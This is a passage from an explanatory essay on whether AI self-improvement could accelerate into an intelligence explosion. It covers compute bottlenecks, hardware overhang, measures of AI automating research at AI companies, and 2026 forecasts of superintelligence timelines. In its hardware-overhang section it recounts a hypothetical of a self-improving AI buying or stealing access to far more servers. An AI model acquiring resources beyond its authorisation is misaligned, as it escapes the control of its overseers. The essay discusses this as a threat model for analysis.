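In the equations above, each improvement starts helping immediately, but in practice developers have to design, train and test a model before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines how explosive growth can be.

If every generation of software takes three months and is twice as good as the last, software improves 16-fold a year. This growth is extremely fast but still exponential. If each generation also brings a bigger proportional improvement than the one before, growth becomes faster than exponential. It still can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then. Infinite growth by a particular date would require the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time.

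The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much a delay can slow growth. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). The neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared late. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second.

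Chan and colleagues estimate that by the ninth doubling, software would be doubling in about 16 days, while large training runs now take three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would have to train much faster or keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it isn't clear how far either could go.

The delays are longer for hardware. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take over the work behind Moore's law. Chips twice as fast make these researchers think twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the generation time shrinks to zero and computing power becomes infinite after four years. In reality, manufacturers would still have to refit factories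 and make the chips, and each doubling has needed more researchers and money than the last.

Ord thinks there is probably a shortest possible generation time. If so, progress would speed up as AI took over from people, then grow exponentially at a much higher rate before levelling off near some limit. A forecaster who saw monthly growth rise from 10% to 20% to 30% would have good evidence of acceleration, but not of growth heading towards infinity.

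### Could a shortage of compute stop the software loop?

AI systems doing research would need compute both to run and to do experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, additional AI researchers might soon have no compute left to test their ideas. How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful while compute stays the same. Total research effort rises about 30-fold if σ = 2 and tenfold if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it. When σ is below 1, the software loop can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion.

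Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their results depend almost entirely on how they count compute:

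- Counted in FLOP, compute is a good substitute for labour, with σ = 2.58. FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of them per employee.
- Counted in experiments as large as the company's biggest models, compute can't replace labour at all. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. The biggest models grew so quickly that one experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, yet compute still took a growing share of spending.

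We can't tell from the data which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which the −0.10 estimate depends on, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 isn't very secure either. It falls to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently.

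It would help to know how far researchers can rely on small experiments, since many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one. AI researchers might also get better at choosing experiments, so they would learn more from each FLOP.

The software loop could also run short of training compute, because methods such as the transformer seem to help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the software level or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the software level from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until developers get more chips. If AI research worked like this, hardware growth would determine how fast the loop runs.

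### Hardware overhang

The best argument that existing chips matter rests on a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that current software can't yet use well. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that becomes able to improve itself and then buys or steals access to far more servers. It could expand very quickly because nobody would have to build new chip factories first.

Data centres already hold enough chips for a large increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If a researcher's working day takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's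 models.

An overhang could produce a burst of progress even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating. Suppose that, in the case where progress slows down (with λ = 0.7), a developer can suddenly put ten times as much compute into research. Progress becomes five times as fast, so the first doubling takes 2.4 months instead of 12. The doublings then lengthen until they take 12 months again, about three and a half years later. By then the software is roughly 200 times better, an improvement that would otherwise have taken over 17 years.

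Years of ordinary hardware growth could end in something that looks like an explosion when the necessary software arrives. The more chips companies have built by then, the bigger the jump. But the number of chips doesn't show when the software will arrive, and very few chips in household devices would contribute, because most can't hold a large model or exchange data quickly.

The overhang may also disappear gradually. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though that share must have started below 1%. The increase suggests that companies move their chips to AI-led work as soon as this becomes useful, which leaves fewer for a sudden jump later. In addition, most of the world's AI chips are needed for other work, such as serving customers.

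### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or more compute. They multiply three quantities, and the result has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The gain in research from better AI.** This is the increase in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It is the least certain of the three.
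- **The gain in capability from better software.** They put this at 6.5, which means that software ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to the index.

With these values, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly that period, the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI rose from almost none to fourfold, which is 9% a point and well below the 15% needed.

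The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates when it includes later training stages, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Faster growth in research input would raise the threshold again.

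Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The gain from each extra point is also probably rising, since early language models were of no use to researchers.

AI companies publish several measures of how much research their models do. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made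 the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

These figures show a real change, but they don't measure the speed of AI progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from the last and probably hardest tasks, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that is an even weaker measure because longer programs aren't necessarily better.

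AI also helps more with some parts of research than with others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that AI agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply, and less well at pre-training, where full-scale tests are slow and expensive. Progress could then come in spurts. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, an AI can at most double that speed before it has to look for gains elsewhere.

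Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. The 22 authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work firsthand but also have an interest in how people see it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the trend to lead to fully self-improving AI if it goes far enough, "given enough compute", but says this is not inevitable.

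### Could self-improvement fizzle out?

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to question whether self-improvement would accelerate at all. He pointed out on the blog of CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency had grown exponentially.

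If designing AI is like playing chess, a machine's speed of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly. Yudkowsky calls a similar possibility an "intelligence fizzle". He doubts it because human evolution didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence.

Felten's evidence depends on the scale used to measure chess skill. As Ord explains, the usual measure, Elo ratings, is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so linear growth in rating points is exponential growth in the odds. Nobody knows whether skill at designing AI behaves more like the points or the odds, so this doesn't refute Felten, but it does mean we can't use chess to determine whether self-improvement would fizzle. Direct estimates of research returns are more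 relevant, but their ranges include both the possibility that it would fizzle and the possibility that it wouldn't.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of the hypothesis need rapid growth to last through many rounds of improvement and haven't given enough evidence that it would. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up all the others, and physics limits how far chips can improve. Like Felten, he notes that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance.

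Moore's law is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that sustaining it took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, during which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research therefore brought roughly five doublings of output, and anything above one is enough for acceleration. Forethought bases its odds for chip technology partly on this record, though it expects a lower return on research when AI replaces only the thinking and chips get closer to their physical limits.

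Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome them, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. If a slow step were holding up AI research, AI would do a growing share of the work while software improved no faster than before. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening, because companies have begun to publish how much work their AI does but not how quickly their training methods are improving.

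## What do current forecasts of superintelligence take from hardware growth?

Outsiders can track the growth of compute fairly well but can't measure how quickly training methods are improving, which makes it tempting to forecast superintelligence from compute alone.

### A date from compute alone

The largest training run in September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass 10^28 FLOP in the summer of 2027 and 10^35 in about 2037. Two forecasters who agreed about hardware would therefore give dates ten years apart if one thought superintelligence takes 10^28 FLOP and the other thought it takes 10^35. Nobody has measured the threshold, so it's impossible to tell from the growth of compute alone which of them is right.

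The table gives dates for three thresholds. The first column uses the recent growth rate, and the second uses half that rate, 2.5 times a year. The third combines the recent rate with algorithmic progress of three times a year, so its thresholds refer to compute used with 2025 methods.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | 5× a year, plus better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
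| 10^28 | 2027 | end of 2028 | autumn 2026 |
| 10^31 | 2031 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10^35 | 2037 | 2046 | 2032 |

One of these dates, the autumn of 2026, has already passed. Superintelligence would have arrived then if 10^28 FLOP with 2025 methods had been enough and both trends had held.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the threshold from evidence. *Bio Anchors* used biology. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws, then combines the estimate with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and available compute. Both methods produce a date only after someone has chosen how to convert brain activity or text prediction into a level of ability.

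### Models with hardware as one input

Tom Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 kept the biological threshold but let AI speed up research on the way there. It works roughly like this:

1. Divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks.
2. Estimate how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them.
3. As AI takes over tasks, add its work to the total research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments.
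4. Work out how much this research improves the software, multiply by training compute to get the new effective compute, and repeat.

Compute is therefore used to train the AI, run it as a worker and test its ideas. Epoch AI's GATE model takes the same approach but also includes automation's effects on the wider economy, which feed back into AI progress. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2034. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the original date from Davidson's model as 2040, while Alexander's account gives 2043.

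The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Its forecasting model has three stages, which end in different milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI can do all the company's research, including choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste.
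- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Compute affects the forecast dates in two ways. More training compute raises effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is. Compute for experiments limits how fast human or AI researchers can improve the software. In most of the project's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

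The project's own revisions give some idea of how much hardware matters. When it replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, the median date for automating coding moved back by up to five years. About one year of this came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out. (A median date is one with even odds of the event coming before or after it.)

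Hardware still matters after AI has taken over the research. With the median settings, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, so research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In some of the others, the intelligence explosion fades and AI needs more chips to become superintelligent.

### A simpler version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses, so it is hard to see which ones determine the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces it to eight. Its main equation is:

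research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of all tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The exponent α measures how much extra labour helps, and ζ measures how much extra compute helps.

The automated share, f, also depends on compute because it rises with effective compute, C × S, where S is software efficiency. At the model's start, software efficiency improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Hardware directly supplies 37% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. It also contributes indirectly, because experiments use compute.

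The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. This date depends most on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and on how much more capable AI must become to take over the remaining tasks. With a middling value for the required increase in capability, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 100,000 times as much effective compute, or four and a half years of growth at 13-fold a year.

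METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Its model includes only this one path for hardware, so its range of dates doesn't account for a serious chip shortage or an unexpected boom.

None of these models uses the number of connected devices or the volume of sensor data as an input. The only hardware they include is the chips that AI developers can train and run models on, so adding Son's trillion devices wouldn't change the forecasts.

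### What sets the dates

The AI Futures Project extends measurements of what AI can already do until they reach the level it thinks an Automated Coder would need, rather than taking its threshold from the brain.

Its first such measure was METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for 50% success on software tasks doubled about every seven months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a faster rate because newer models had stayed on the steeper trend that began in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a doubling time of four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated four and a half.

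Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Time horizons have two serious weaknesses as a basis for dates. First, nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. METR points out that changing the one parameter for how doublings change in difficulty can move the project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Second, the horizon depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with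 few resources than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. The gap between these two types is up to 60-fold, or about six doublings, which would take two years at the recent rate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more measures in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the forecast, the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of about May 2028.

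Small differences in the assumed starting point change the forecast substantially. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, the same calculation gives spring 2029. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, an Automated Coder arrives in late 2027.

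The other new measure is revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and extrapolated this trend to estimate the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder. This measure is less direct, since revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much it charges. Revenue has also been growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

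All three measures gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the forecasters found encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already thought.

The simple uplift calculation doesn't include hardware. It assumes that whatever has been driving the uplift will continue. The full model includes compute, but Brendan Halstead noted in August that its compute projections hadn't changed since December, although he now expected more spending on data centres. So the project moved its dates forward by more than a year in April without any new forecast of hardware growth.

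### The report from inside Anthropic

The largest change came in November, after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure.

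Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods give these central dates:

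| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

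The date in the last row moves later when the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from one company over about a year. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, close to the figure the forecasters had used for May. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

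METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers can't check it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

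In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't test those models, so it would help to see whether the faster trend continues as Anthropic releases them.

METR's finding about training compute is also consistent with hardware having caused some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Taking this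 into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The split is partly a matter of definition, since on his account Anthropic would want the extra compute because AI had made it more useful. It still matters for forecasting, because a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration if it depends on more compute for experiments.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect of such a slowdown on time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers find better methods only as fast as they can run experiments. Compute then drives both training and better methods. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that one is proportional to the other:

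growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double, 14 months instead of seven. (Halving the growth rate here means going from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, because the rates are logarithmic.)

The researchers checked part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. As the theory predicts, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

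They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

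These dates are somewhat outdated, since the AI Futures Project now uses a doubling time of about four months rather than seven. The more important limitation is the assumption that only compute limits the search for better methods. This rules out a software feedback loop, so the long delays apply only if AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against this theory, because training compute wasn't growing any faster than before. But the theory could still be right if compute for experiments was growing faster, as Tadepalli suggests.

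### Limits on power, chips and money

Most forecasters expect compute growth to slow around the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, limited most by electricity and then by chip supply. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from September 2025, it would reach that size in mid-2029.

A rough calculation shows why power is a problem. The AI chips sold by January 2026 would take over 10 gigawatts to run. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times as large by January 2030 and would need 390 gigawatts at the same efficiency. The United States uses a bit under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If chips became 40% more efficient each year, the 2030 stock would need about 100 gigawatts, still a lot to build in four years.

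Chip supply can't grow quickly because new factories take years to build. AI chips also need fast memory stacked close to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A memory shortage would delay finished chips even if the processor factories had spare capacity.

Money may be less of a constraint than it seems. If each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, computing power could grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grew only 1.8-fold. In Todd's figures, revenue has recently grown much faster than that. But at 1.8-fold growth, spending would still be ten times as high after four years, and AI companies currently depend on investors for most of the money they spend. If investors lost confidence, compute growth could slow long before electricity ran short.

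Toby Ord said in a 2026 online discussion of his essays on AI and compute that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. By contrast, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no major obstacle in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

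These limits matter much more to forecasts for the 2030s than to forecasts for 2027. Most of the chips that will train models next year are already in data centres or on order, so a shortage in 2029 can't delay an AI researcher that arrives in 2027. If that AI researcher doesn't arrive, progress over the next few years will depend more on how many chips companies can get.

### Why the forecasts disagree

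Current forecasts range from 2027 to around 2050, but they don't all describe the same event.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all of an AI company's research | 2027 |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
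| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Roughly the same community gives dates four years apart on its two questions because the questions use different definitions. The definition with the later date requires physical skills as well as knowledge, including assembling a model car.

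The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short could delay the date by years. The experts give a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

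The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for every occupation being fully automated. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that many experts hadn't thought about the question in much detail.

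The forecasts also rely on evidence from different times. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates predate METR's report on Anthropic, which led Lifland to move his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

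A Superhuman AI Researcher would not be a superintelligence either. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and superintelligence is a step beyond that. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that the transition from an Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. He expected the transition to be faster than his model predicted, partly because AI would also help to design and build hardware. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) likewise expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate its own research.

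The AI Futures Project's dates also depend on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That may not happen, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If the companies did slow down, superintelligence could arrive much later than forecast, even if chip production kept growing on schedule.
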